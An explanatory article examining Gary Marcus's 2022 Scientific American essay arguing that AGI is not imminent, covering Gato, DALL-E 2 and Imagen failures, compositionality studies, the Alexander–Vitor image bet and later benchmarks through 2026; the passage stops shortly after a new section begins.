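# Gary Marcus's 2022 Scientific American essay arguing that artificial general intelligence is not imminent

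## What did the essay argue, and what was it answering?

The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* in Scientific American on 6 June 2022. He argued that the most celebrated AI systems of that spring still made the kinds of mistakes critics had described for years, and that human-level AI remained a long way off. Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and founded Geometric Intelligence, which Uber later bought. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had already made much of the same case in their 2019 book, *Rebooting AI*.

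Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. A week before the essay, Marcus defined it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* as a flexible, general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" match or exceed a human's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who helped to coin the term, said he was happy with that definition. Reliability is the demanding part, because a system that is brilliant at a hundred tasks but fails unpredictably does not qualify. When Legg in 2023 described AGI as beating typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, Marcus objected that this lowered the bar, because nobody wants a calculator that is merely better at arithmetic than the average person.

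The systems he criticised all used deep learning, in which engineers build a network of many layers of simple numerical units, feed it a large amount of data, and adjust the strengths of the connections (the parameters) until the output fits. The scaling hypothesis is the view that larger models, more data and more computing power will turn this method into AGI without fundamentally new ideas. Marcus's favourite test of the hypothesis was compositionality, the way the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement. "Horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" contain the same words but describe different scenes, and anyone who knows English can picture both.

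### The spring of 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description (a prompt). According to Marcus's *Horse rides astronaut*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted forty-five minutes after the announcement that AGI was going to be "wild". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had access to the system, shared it with Marcus and Davis. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) reported on fourteen deliberately awkward prompts, with ten images for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one image that fully matched the description, but none produced ten. The three found the visual quality stunning and compositionality "particularly problematic".

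Gato followed on 12 May. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues, 2022) described how DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had trained a single network to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. What was new was the range of tasks one network could do. The Decoder, in *Deepmind: Is "Gato" a precursor for general artificial intelligence?*, reported that Gato reached about half of expert performance on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, well behind specialised systems. Gato was small, with 1.18 billion parameters against the 175 billion of OpenAI's text generator GPT-3. The largest of the three sizes DeepMind had trained did best, so for people who believed in scaling, the obvious next step was to train a larger one.

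A column on the technology news site The Next Web, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022), likened Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. On 14 May Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and co-author of the Gato paper, answered the column on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

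In the rest of the thread, which The Next Web printed in full, de Freitas listed what remained to be done: models had to become bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, with better memory, more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". Solving these problems, he wrote, "is what will deliver AGI". He said that research on them was necessary, giving the example of S4, a network design for handling long sequences, and that "Philosophy about symbols" was not. Symbols here are the explicit tokens and rules of logic and ordinary programming, which Marcus had long wanted to combine with neural networks. De Freitas was making the enormous claim that the conceptual problems were over and only technical ones remained. But he did not say that AGI had arrived or that size alone would produce it, and he gave no date.

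Marcus replied at once in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the first issue of a new newsletter. He called the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but admitted that the name was "not entirely fair", since de Freitas knew that enlarging the models would not be enough. His main objection was that the errors the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker had pointed out in 1988 were still there, even though training data had grown from megabytes to gigabytes and parameter counts from millions to trillions. He added that success on some problems does not guarantee success on others, but he allowed that scaling might still work. Marcus wrote later that year that de Freitas never answered. Others argued with him, but most responded to the newsletter and his earlier articles, and few mentioned the magazine essay by name.

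De Freitas did not speak for all of DeepMind. His colleague Murray Shanahan wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe", but saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation. Two of De Freitas's co-authors on Gato addressed the question in MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it*. Jackie Kay compared such predictions to forecasting the stock market, and Scott Reed said that most people in machine learning would "studiously avoid answering".

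In late May, Google presented Imagen, a text-to-image model that Marcus considered even better than DALL-E 2. It was superb at drawing astronauts riding horses, but when prompted for a horse riding an astronaut, it still put the astronaut on the horse. On 30 May, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered him a bet. The essay came out a week later.

### The argument

In the version of the essay now on the magazine's website, Marcus criticizes deep learning in general. De Freitas had provoked the exchange with a claim about scale, but the word "scale" does not appear in this version. It includes a DeepMind executive's boast that "the game is over" but not his reason for thinking so.

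Marcus starts with errors made by AI systems. When Gato captioned a photograph of a baseball pitcher, two of its top three attempts mentioned players who are not in the picture. DALL-E 2 confused a red cube on a blue cube with a blue cube on a red one. A Tesla on autopilot drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign and slowed only when the human driver intervened. GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic. Marcus sometimes words these observations more strongly than he had reason to. He writes that Imagen, when asked to put the horse on top of the astronaut, "couldn't tell the difference" between that scene and the usual one. Shortly before, he had reported in his newsletter that a Google scientist, Behnam Neyshabur, did get Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut by wording the request differently. It is odd that the essay omits this, because Marcus thought it supported his case. He reasoned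 that if the system could draw the scene, the fault had to lie in how it connected language to images. The essay also omits the newsletter's warning that he was working from the limited material Google had chosen to publish and might be wrong.

Marcus argues that these errors follow a pattern. The systems cope with what is common in their training data and fail on unusual combinations, such as a person and a stop sign in the same place. He explains this more fully in the letter to Musk. Everyday situations supply plenty of data and rare ones (outliers, or edge cases) supply very little, so a method that depends on data looks better than it is. In the essay, Marcus says the field still faces "precisely the same challenges" as before, reliability and unusual circumstances. But the persistence of these problems shows that the method cannot solve them only if one also assumes that a weakness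 which survived earlier growth will survive further growth, and de Freitas would have denied that assumption.

Late in the essay, Marcus briefly lists three flaws in deep learning: the patterns it learns are superficial rather than conceptual, its results are hard to interpret, and those results are hard to use in other processes such as memory and reasoning. He quotes the Harvard computer scientist Les Valiant on the need to unify learning and reasoning. Marcus's examples support only the first flaw, and only if we assume that a system with a real grasp of cubes or stop signs would not make such mistakes. People make mistakes too, but Marcus replied in the newsletter that if either of his children routinely made errors like these, he would take them to a neurologist. That is a fair point about children, but it is disputed whether the same error means the same thing in a machine that works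 quite differently.

Marcus also writes that AI companies are caught in a "local minimum", a term from optimisation for a point where every small step makes things worse even though a better point exists further away. He says they chase benchmarks (standard tests) with tools they poorly understand, when they should be looking for new foundations. He therefore recommends basic research into systems that can learn and reason at the same time. One can accept this advice without sharing his view of when AGI will arrive, since even someone who expected it within ten years might want to know how it worked.

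The essay doesn't fully support its forecast. If deep learning lacks something essential, AGI must wait for a new idea, but the wait will be long only if that idea is hard to find or slow to put to use. Marcus comes closest to arguing this in his letter to Musk, where he says that seven years might not be enough both to invent the missing tools and to take them from the laboratory into production. That is a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive by 2029, but not a reason to expect it to take "decades". According to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed in May that scaling was necessary but insufficient and that basic concepts were missing. But he concluded that because nobody knew how many concepts were missing, "we can't predict how long it's going to take".

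### "Light-years" and "decades"

The essay's best-known phrase, that general-purpose, human-level AI is "likely decades away", appears in the text on Scientific American's website but was probably not in the version Marcus published in June 2022. The trade site Machine Learning Times reposted the opening of the magazine's 6 June text, which has "light-years away" instead, and a second repost of the opening paragraphs has the same words. The June version also included a sentence, since removed, about Musk's expectation of AGI by 2029.

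The change probably dates from the October 2022 print issue. Wikipedia's article *Gary Marcus* lists the essay in that issue under a new title, "Artificial Confidence". The app Curio released an audio version on 6 October, with the phrase "decades away" in its summary. The current text refers to a system "released this past May", a phrase more natural in autumn than in the first week of June. This evidence isn't proof, because the summary may be a paraphrase and the magazine's page has no note of a revision.

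The revision makes some difference to anyone scoring the forecast. "Light-years away" is a figure of speech that gives no date. The only date readers had in June was Musk's 2029, which Marcus was disputing. "Decades", read literally, means 2042 or later. The revision made the forecast more cautious by adding "likely", but it also gave the forecast a date that could prove wrong.

### Press releases and closed doors

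Marcus also complains that "we know only what the companies want us to know" about their research. The largest AI research teams had moved from universities to corporations, which in his view "have no incentive to play fair". He says they practise "publication by press release", avoid peer review and show "demoware", software that looks good in a demonstration but may not work outside it.

Several of Marcus's own examples fit poorly with that last sentence. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the cube failure in their DALL-E 2 paper, as Marcus and colleagues acknowledged in April. The riding horse came from Google's paper on Imagen. The essay also quotes a sentence about how eating a sock helps the brain after meditation, which comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers had asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating,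 and they printed the reply to illustrate a "simple mistake", that the model sometimes accepts a false premise, so the company evidently did want people to know. The essay attributes the reply to GPT-3, but it came from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training. Marcus has a stronger case when he says that such failures get buried in the fine print while the headlines focus on other things.

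Marcus was right that DeepMind announced Gato before outside review, but he was too quick to judge the motive. After the May announcement, Reed and colleagues also put the paper through peer review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that posts its reviews publicly on OpenReview. The final version dates from November 2022, six months after the headlines and five months after the essay, which was also too late for the October issue.

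The complaint about access is stronger. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, Marcus recounts that he and Davis asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 in 2020. Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer, promised them an invitation with "special priority", but it never came. They ran about 150 prompts through a stranger's account instead. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone in November 2021, so that grievance no longer applied by the time of the essay, but Marcus got no answer when he asked for access to DALL-E 2, and none from Google about Imagen. He called this "scandalous". OpenAI did give permission to print the DALL-E 2 images from the fourteen tests, and one of the system's creators, Aditya Ramesh, helped with clarifications. Still, fourteen prompts on a borrowed account are a poor basis for judging a system, and Marcus himself said such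 tests could give him "a pretty good hunch" at most.

### Checkable claims

The present text of the essay contains six claims that one can hold against the record:

- General-purpose, human-level AI, able to understand articles and videos or deal with unexpected obstacles, is "likely decades away".
- The field is stuck on reliability and unusual circumstances, and (implied more than stated) will stay stuck without new foundations.
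- Driverless cars, automated radiologists and all-purpose digital agents are products that companies have demonstrated and publicised but "never delivered". This describes 2022.
- AI "will likely experience a winter of deflated expectations".
- Investment will dry up if unreliability and the failure to cope with outliers persist.
- In that case there may be solid advances in machine translation and in speech and object recognition, and "too little else to show for all the premature hype".

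## What did Gato and DALL-E 2 get wrong, and why?

Gato, DALL-E 2 and Imagen worked in quite different ways, and the explanation for one system's mistake often doesn't fit another's. The essay nevertheless treats their mistakes as signs of a single underlying problem.

### How Gato worked

Language models work on tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or pieces of words. For Gato, Reed and colleagues turned almost everything else into tokens too. They gave each piece of text a number below 32,000. Button presses on an Atari controller were already whole numbers. For a robot's joint movements, they divided the range of possible values into 1,024 numbered bins. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and had a small network convert each square into a list of numbers. Then they put everything into a single sequence, in which each observation by the player or robot was followed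 by a separator, the action it took, and its next observation.

A transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, learned to predict the next item in such sequences. It had 24 layers and trained for about four days. Only its predictions of text and actions were scored in training, not those of images. To play a game, Gato took in the screen and produced an action token by token, and the game then supplied the next screen. The network could handle only 1,024 tokens at once, sometimes just a few moments of play, so the team usually gave it part of a successful demonstration first to indicate the task.

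Most of Gato's training data came from specialist programs, which it learned to imitate. Of the 604 tasks, 596 involved controlling something, and the other eight appear to be datasets of text and images. Captioning was a small part of the training, since the four datasets of images with descriptions made up less than 3% of the mix.

The scores run from 0 for random play to 100 for the specialist, which was usually the system that had generated Gato's training data for that task. Gato passed 80% on 35 of 45 simulated robot-arm tasks, but 90% on only three. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. When the team trained the same design on Atari alone, it did so at 44 of 51, which suggests that training a model of this size on many kinds of tasks reduced its performance.

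Marcus wrote in Scientific American that Gato did well on every task in DeepMind's report but "rarely as well as other contemporary systems". He was right about the comparison on the simulated tasks, but with a real robot arm, Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as a system trained only for that task. He was too generous in saying that Gato did well on every task. On nine of thirty tasks in a standard control suite, it scored less than half as high as the specialist system, and DeepMind described its chat as often "superficial or factually incorrect".

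### The baseball captions

The three baseball captions that Marcus presents as Gato's "top three guesses" were random samples. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can always take the most likely token, or it can draw one at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. Reed and colleagues drew at random, at a "temperature" of 0.9, which favours likely tokens slightly more than the raw probabilities do. They printed the first three captions drawn for each picture, without picking the good ones. The captions are therefore not ranked by quality, and the correct one came first by luck. Nobody outside DeepMind could tell which caption Gato gave the highest probability.

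Random sampling doesn't excuse Gato's errors, because captions that turned up twice in three draws can't have been very improbable. But a system whose second-best answer is wrong may still have a good best answer, and random draws don't show how it ranks its answers.

Gato sampled its captions one token at a time, which may also explain why they mentioned players who weren't in the photograph. After "A baseball player at", the word "bat" was likely almost regardless of what the photograph showed, and mentioning a batter makes mentioning a catcher likely. This is a guess, since DeepMind did not publish the probabilities, but it fits Marcus's view that Gato relied on rough statistical similarity. For another picture, Gato produced one caption about a man biting a kite and another about a truck with a kite painted on the back.

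Still, Marcus overstates his case when he writes that the system "has no idea what is actually in the picture" beyond such approximations. All three captions name the right sport, and the second correctly describes a man throwing a ball, though it wrongly says he is throwing it at a pitcher. Reed and colleagues showed this weakness openly and themselves called the captioning "rudimentary". The model was small, and most of its training was on other things.

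### How DALL-E 2 lost track of colours

DALL-E 2 first turned a caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a picture, and then generated the picture from it. It used the embeddings of CLIP, an earlier OpenAI system with one network for pictures and another for text. OpenAI trained the two networks together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, and mismatched pairs produce different ones.

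Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, described the two stages they built on top of CLIP. A network called the prior turned the caption into the CLIP embedding of a suitable picture. A decoder then turned the embedding into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and two further networks enlarged the result. If y is the caption, x the picture and z the picture's embedding, then

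P(x | y) = P(z | y) × P(x | z, y)

The probability of a picture given the caption is the probability that the prior produces the picture's embedding from the caption, times the probability that the decoder makes that picture from the embedding and the caption. The decoder can recover whatever the embedding leaves out only from the caption. The team fed the caption to the decoder separately, hoping that it would supply what CLIP missed, but found that it offered "little help" in matching properties to objects.

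The captions "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and "a blue cube on top of a red cube" contain the same words. CLIP was trained to match each picture with its caption from among many others, most of which described something else entirely, so an embedding that registered red, blue and cubes would nearly always be enough. This training did little to make CLIP record which cube has which colour. If both captions lead to nearly the same embedding, DALL-E 2's decoder has to fill in the arrangement more or less by chance. Marcus and colleagues pointed to supporting evidence from Winoground, a test on which CLIP did no better than chance at matching pictures with captions that use the same words in a different order.

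Ramesh and colleagues also ran a test without captions. They encoded existing pictures with CLIP and had the decoder rebuild them from the embedding. The rebuilt pictures mixed up the colours of two objects, and in another case their relative sizes. So at least part of the information was lost in the embedding, and misreading English can't be the whole explanation. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) documented a related fault, in which a single word in the prompt could play two roles in the picture, so that a property spread from one object to another.

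GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that worked from the caption without a CLIP embedding, did better on the cube prompt. OpenAI had accepted a weaker match to the caption in exchange for more variety. Raters comparing the two systems found DALL-E 2's pictures more diverse about 70% of the time, but thought they matched the caption better only about 45% of the time. The cubes are weaker evidence against deep learning than the essay implies, because GLIDE was also a deep-learning system and DALL-E 2's errors most likely came from one design choice, its use of the CLIP embedding.

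### The horse and the astronaut

Imagen, the system that kept putting the astronaut on the horse, read captions with T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, rather than with CLIP. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. They also gave the image network the whole sequence of word embeddings rather than only a single summary. To test the result, they wrote DrawBench, 200 prompts in eleven categories, and asked raters to choose between batches of eight images. In every category, raters preferred the images made with T5-XXL to those made with CLIP for matching the caption. Imagen also beat DALL-E 2 by a wide margin on colours and positions, which are what the cube prompt tests.

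"A horse riding an astronaut" was one of Google's own DrawBench prompts, in a category of conflicting scenes where Saharia and colleagues admitted that both Imagen and DALL-E 2 struggled. Imagen still produced some good pictures for another prompt in that category, a panda making latte art. That scene is just as unlikely, so novelty alone may not have been the problem. Unlike the panda prompt, the horse prompt uses words that also suggest a more familiar scene, an astronaut riding a horse.

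Neyshabur, who posted on Twitter as bneyshabur (2022), succeeded with the rewordings "A horse riding on back of an astronaut" and "A horse riding on shoulders of an astronaut". The "shoulders" version worked almost every time. Neyshabur thought it contained more hints, whereas "on back of" often goes with riding a horse.

Marcus concluded that the original failure could "only have one explanation": the system did not understand the phrase. The rewording does show that Imagen was able to draw the scene, but another explanation is possible. The word order may have had a weak effect, outweighed by the usual arrangement of horses and riders until extra words strengthened it. Marcus ruled out a strong expectation about who rides whom because a few words overcame it, but those words could have overcome a real expectation.

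Neyshabur's success doesn't prove understanding either. People carry things on their shoulders and horses don't, so a system that matched keywords and ignored grammar might well have put the horse on the astronaut. "Shoulders" worked better than "back", as one would expect from such a system.

### Larger tests

Marcus and his colleagues tested DALL-E 2 with fourteen prompts. While choosing them, they tried three of their ideas in Google's image search to see how easily it found such pictures, then dropped two and changed the third. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every image contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and something with many legs, but none got more than one of the relations right. Marcus and his colleagues noted that the right way to score the results depends on the purpose, since an illustrator can pick the best of ten images,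 but a safety-critical system has to be right nearly every time.

In August 2022, *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) reported a larger test. It combined each of fifteen basic relations, such as "in", "under", "pushing" and "helping", with five randomly chosen pairs from a list of twelve people, animals and things. This gave 75 short prompts. Conwell and Ullman collected 18 images for each prompt, 1,350 in all, and asked 169 people to select the images that matched. On average, people judged that 22% of the images matched their prompts. No relation had a match rate significantly above 50%.

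Acceptance rates varied widely between prompts. People accepted 87% of the images for "child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman suspected that the first prompt did well because children and bowls often appear together in the training data, and that DALL-E 2 had no general understanding of touching. They also contrasted "a spoon in a cup", which worked, with "a cup on a spoon", which did not. That pair doesn't isolate the effect of word order, because the preposition changes too.

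Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on eight grammatical phenomena, including passives, negation and word order. They used five sets of prompts for each and graded the first images it returned. Average scores, calculated from their appendix, ranged from 5% for passives to 50% for ambiguous sentences. The word-order results are the most relevant to the horse example. All four images for "The man is watering the plant" were right, but none were for "The plant is watering the man". Three of four images correctly showed a mother combing a boy, but none correctly showed a boy combing his mother, even though that scene is plausible.

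Some of the grading was severe. "The flowerpot was broken by the man" scored zero because no image included the man, though all but one showed a broken flowerpot. Leivada and colleagues also compared DALL-E 2 with young children, who master these constructions early. But the studies they cite are about how children use and understand sentences, which is a different task from drawing them.

None of these tests could show what DALL-E 2 had seen in training. Stable Diffusion, a rival text-to-image model, had public training data, and Lovering and Pavlick (2023) used it in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* to measure the suspected effect of a scene's familiarity. They searched about 1.3 billion captions for combinations of subject, verb and object, such as "dog, chase, ball". Then they generated one image for each of 769 combinations and had five people rate each image.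 When the reversed scene never occurred in the data, each tenfold increase in how often the requested scene occurred was associated with a rating 0.31 higher, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

Lovering and Pavlick expected the model to draw a scene less well when the reverse scene was common. Across the whole dataset, it tended to. But when the requested scene was absent from the training data, the frequency of the reverse made no significant difference. They "did not find strong evidence" that horses riding astronauts fail because astronauts riding horses are common. The usual role of each word mattered more. A ball is normally the thing chased, so the model drew it badly as the chaser, and by the same logic it would draw a horse badly as a rider.

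Lovering and Pavlick concluded that the model probably mixed and matched pieces of its training data rather than applying abstract rules, which is close to what Marcus had argued. They added that such rough methods had produced far more behaviour that looked compositional than people once thought possible. This complicates his argument, because if a system without rules of grammar can get most sentences right, one has to decide whether compositionality depends on what the system produces or on how it works inside.

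### What one could conclude in 2022

When the essay appeared in June, Marcus's evidence consisted of the fourteen prompts, the companies' own papers and some pictures from Twitter. Larger studies later mostly confirmed that the errors were real and easy to reproduce, but they did not measure how often an ordinary user would meet them. Random pairing produces requests like "a box on a knife", so the 22% is weak evidence about everyday prompts. Hard cases are still a fair test of reliability, since a reliable system has to handle them too. Showing that a system "couldn't tell the difference" between two scenes requires many images of both, and outsiders could not get them from Imagen because Google had withheld it, citing the risk of misuse and social biases in the training data.

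The evidence was thinnest on the question that divided Marcus and de Freitas. None of the outside studies compared small and large versions of the same model. Saharia and colleagues did, and found that enlarging the language model improved the match between caption and picture. But they measured that match with CLIP, which was poor at telling apart captions that used the same words in a different order.

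Leivada and colleagues nevertheless argued that the failures were not "merely due to details of technical implementation" and reflected a basic difference from human language. They may have been right about grammar, but OpenAI had already pointed to a technical detail behind the errors in the colours of cubes. Only tests of newer models could show whether the other errors would persist. When *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) repeated Conwell and Ullman's test on DALL-E 3, the scores rose for every relation.

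## Did larger models fix the failures, and did that answer Marcus?

Newer systems have fixed many of the failures Marcus listed in 2022, and they can now draw a horse riding an astronaut. Marcus had expected particular examples to be fixed but denied that this would mean much, and he argued about it with the blogger Scott Alexander in June 2022.

### The exchange with Alexander

Alexander had been trying to make stained-glass designs with DALL-E 2 and predicted that a few months of research would fix most of its mistakes. A reader, Vitor, called this naive. He thought the system lacked a world model, an internal representation of things, their relations and their causes that a system can reason with. Alexander defended his prediction in *My Bet* by pointing to what had happened to language models. He took his examples from articles Marcus had published in 2020 and did not discuss the Scientific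 American essay.

Alexander gave the newest version of GPT-3 prompts that earlier models had failed. It got between five and seven right of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. One prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another. GPT-2 had given the total as five, and the new model gave it as three. The new model scored four and a half on the six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers. In the new model's answer, the lawyer still went to court in a bathing suit, but now knew that this was not normal. Alexander also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published ones.

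He concluded that each failure on Marcus's lists disappears "within a year or two", after which Marcus finds new ones. He allowed that Marcus might still be right that GPT is a scientific revolution away from intelligence, but argued that errors the next model corrects are not evidence of that.

Marcus accepted that the models had improved but argued that the same problem remained, though it showed up in different examples. He said the models still had trouble with physical, social and practical reasoning because they had no world model, and that more text had made them better at matching patterns with "zero qualitative change". He offered to bet that he and Davis could make GPT-4 fail within a day, but allowed that it might make fewer glaring mistakes and need longer prompts to trip it up. His position was hard to test because he would not count a falling error rate against it and gave no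 other way to tell whether a model had a world model.

Davis objected that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. A model that answers every question correctly half the time, by luck, would get half of its earlier failures right on a retest even if nothing had changed. Davis ran all the questions from the 2020 article on GPT-3 through the newer model and found fewer absurd answers and some corrections, but also some new mistakes. Marcus reported that the overall gain was much more modest than one might have expected, though he gave no score.

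In a second reply, Alexander declined the bet because he also expected GPT-4 to fail at plenty of things. But he noted that GPT-3, with about a hundred billion parameters, reasoned better than GPT-2, with about a billion. He put the brain at a hundred trillion, an estimate he called "irresponsible." He did not see how anyone could conclude that a brain-sized model would fail from two small models when the larger was clearly better.

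Alexander also suggested that human reasoning may grow out of pattern-matching. On this view, the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds more abstract ones on top, and some of the most abstract eventually work like logic. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a world model. He also pointed out that evolution had little time to produce a new kind of brain between chimpanzees and people, but enough to enlarge the existing one. One child is weak evidence, and a child with a world model would still get some questions wrong. But Alexander was only about 50% confident in the theory. He objected that Marcus treated it as refuted, and he was right, because we can't tell from two models that improve with size where the improvement will stop.

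Alexander ended with five forecasts. The fourth mentions neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks and symbols that Marcus favours.

| Alexander's forecast | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model appears that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | True in substance |
| Before 2030, one makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might beat a ten-year-old | 66% | Close on text, weaker on pictures |
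| The first system most people accept as AGI descends from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| The same, and nobody had to add neurosymbolic systems deliberately | 66% | Open |
| The same, and it needed no further paradigm shift at all, apart from things like sensors and longer inputs | 40% | Open |

The first forecast depends on an admission from Marcus, and the closest he has come is saying that GPT-4o was "markedly better" than DALL-E 2 at making pictures. The last three cannot be settled until most people agree that some system is AGI. Their probabilities fall because each adds a condition to the one before. Alexander's 40% means he thought the existing recipe was more likely than not to fall short in some way. He and Marcus were closer than their tone suggested, and differed mainly over whether the missing piece had to be symbolic.

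### The bet about pictures

Alexander and Vitor had meanwhile agreed on a test. On 1 June 2025 they would ask the best available image model for five pictures:

- in stained glass, a library where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
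- as a 3D render, a fox in lipstick, held by an astronaut in space
- as pixel art, a cathedral with a farmer inside who is holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, on at least three prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern, known for an essay on the scaling hypothesis, would decide. DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. It often put the lipstick on the astronaut.

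Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander gave Google's Imagen three out of five, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. Parti, another Google model, got two, and Stable Diffusion got none. Because Imagen did not generate images of people, he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a small hat as a farmer.

Alexander's readers disputed his claim, and Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI systems, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the llama, because some thought the globe on its rear was not a bell or was not attached, and none saw a farmer in a cathedral. Surge also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, and no one mentioned a bell on a tail or a fox in lipstick. This was a good check, because people who have read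 a prompt tend to see what it describes. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

When Surge AI repeated the test in January 2024, DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts. Nine of its ten cat images were correct, but only two of its ten farmer images were, and none of its llamas had a bell on its tail. Midjourney, a rival system, failed on all fifty images. In 2022 Alexander had predicted that DALL-E 3 would solve all these problems, and he was wrong, despite clear progress.

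Alexander won the bet on the last possible day. His *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* showed that ChatGPT 4o had drawn all five scenes correctly at the first attempt. Gwern agreed, accepting the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander also reported that 4o could not get everything right when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball and a newspaper, plus a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted he could not prove it.

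### Did five prompts settle anything?

Alexander had described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but objected to that description. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so they might have entered the training data, or a company might have commissioned pictures to match them. He also argued that a correct picture does not show how the system produced it. Marcus asked 4o for five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

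Marcus is right that five prompts cannot establish a general ability, and Alexander himself found a failure with a sixth. Contamination is a weaker explanation. In June 2025, shortly before the argument, Marcus's *Image generation* reported that Google's Imagen 4 had failed "horse rides astronaut" four times out of four. Few prompts were better known, so fame alone evidently did not get a prompt fixed. His point about mechanisms also applies to his own evidence. If a correct picture does not prove understanding, the wrong pictures that his 2022 essay relied on do not prove a lack of it.

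*Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a better clue to the mechanism than either man's examples. It reports that image models could draw a cat chasing a mouse but not a mouse chasing a cat, though they could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is about as rare. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. The models reverted to a familiar scene made of the same parts, an effect for which Lovering and Pavlick had found only weak evidence in Stable Diffusion. That fits Marcus's picture of statistical matching, but it is a narrower fault than a general inability to represent who is chasing whom.

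Marcus closed by predicting that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, a year from now, because of inherent limits in large language models.

### Image generation in 2026

In April 2026 a Twitter user asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. Willison (2026), a programmer who had long used a pelican on a bicycle as an informal test, posted the result. Every rider was on the correct mount, though the model gave the astronaut gripping toes and added a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". The picture shows that such a system can draw the scene from a plain description, but not how often it succeeds, since this is a single example that someone chose to share.

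Success rates differ enormously between benchmarks. On GenEval, a test of objects, colours, counts and positions, scores rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), who report that figure in *GenOlympiad*, considered GenEval too easy and wrote 801 much harder prompts. A typical prompt is for 23 dice that add up to 131. Under strict marking, where a picture had to meet every requirement, the best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, succeeded on 23.9% of the prompts.

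One category, in which the prompt contradicts common knowledge, resembles Marcus's horse example. One such prompt describes a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score. GPT-Image-1, the image generator that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and that won Alexander's bet, scored 7.0% in this category. GPT-Image-2 scored 14.0%, and GPT-Image-2.5, from 2026, scored 23.0%. Hu and colleagues chose prompts that are difficult for current models, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary requests. But they support Marcus's view that winning the bet was far from mastery.

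A gentler test gives almost the opposite impression. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) used 48 detailed descriptions of real photographs and gave partial credit. Because the scenes were real, none was as strange as a horse on an astronaut. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100, and Black Forest Labs's FLUX.2 scored 82.3. Both lost points mostly for wrong counts and malformed shapes.

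### What models still misperceive

Gato described baseball players who were not in the photograph it was captioning. Current models caption ordinary photographs far better, but visual perception is still one of their weakest abilities.

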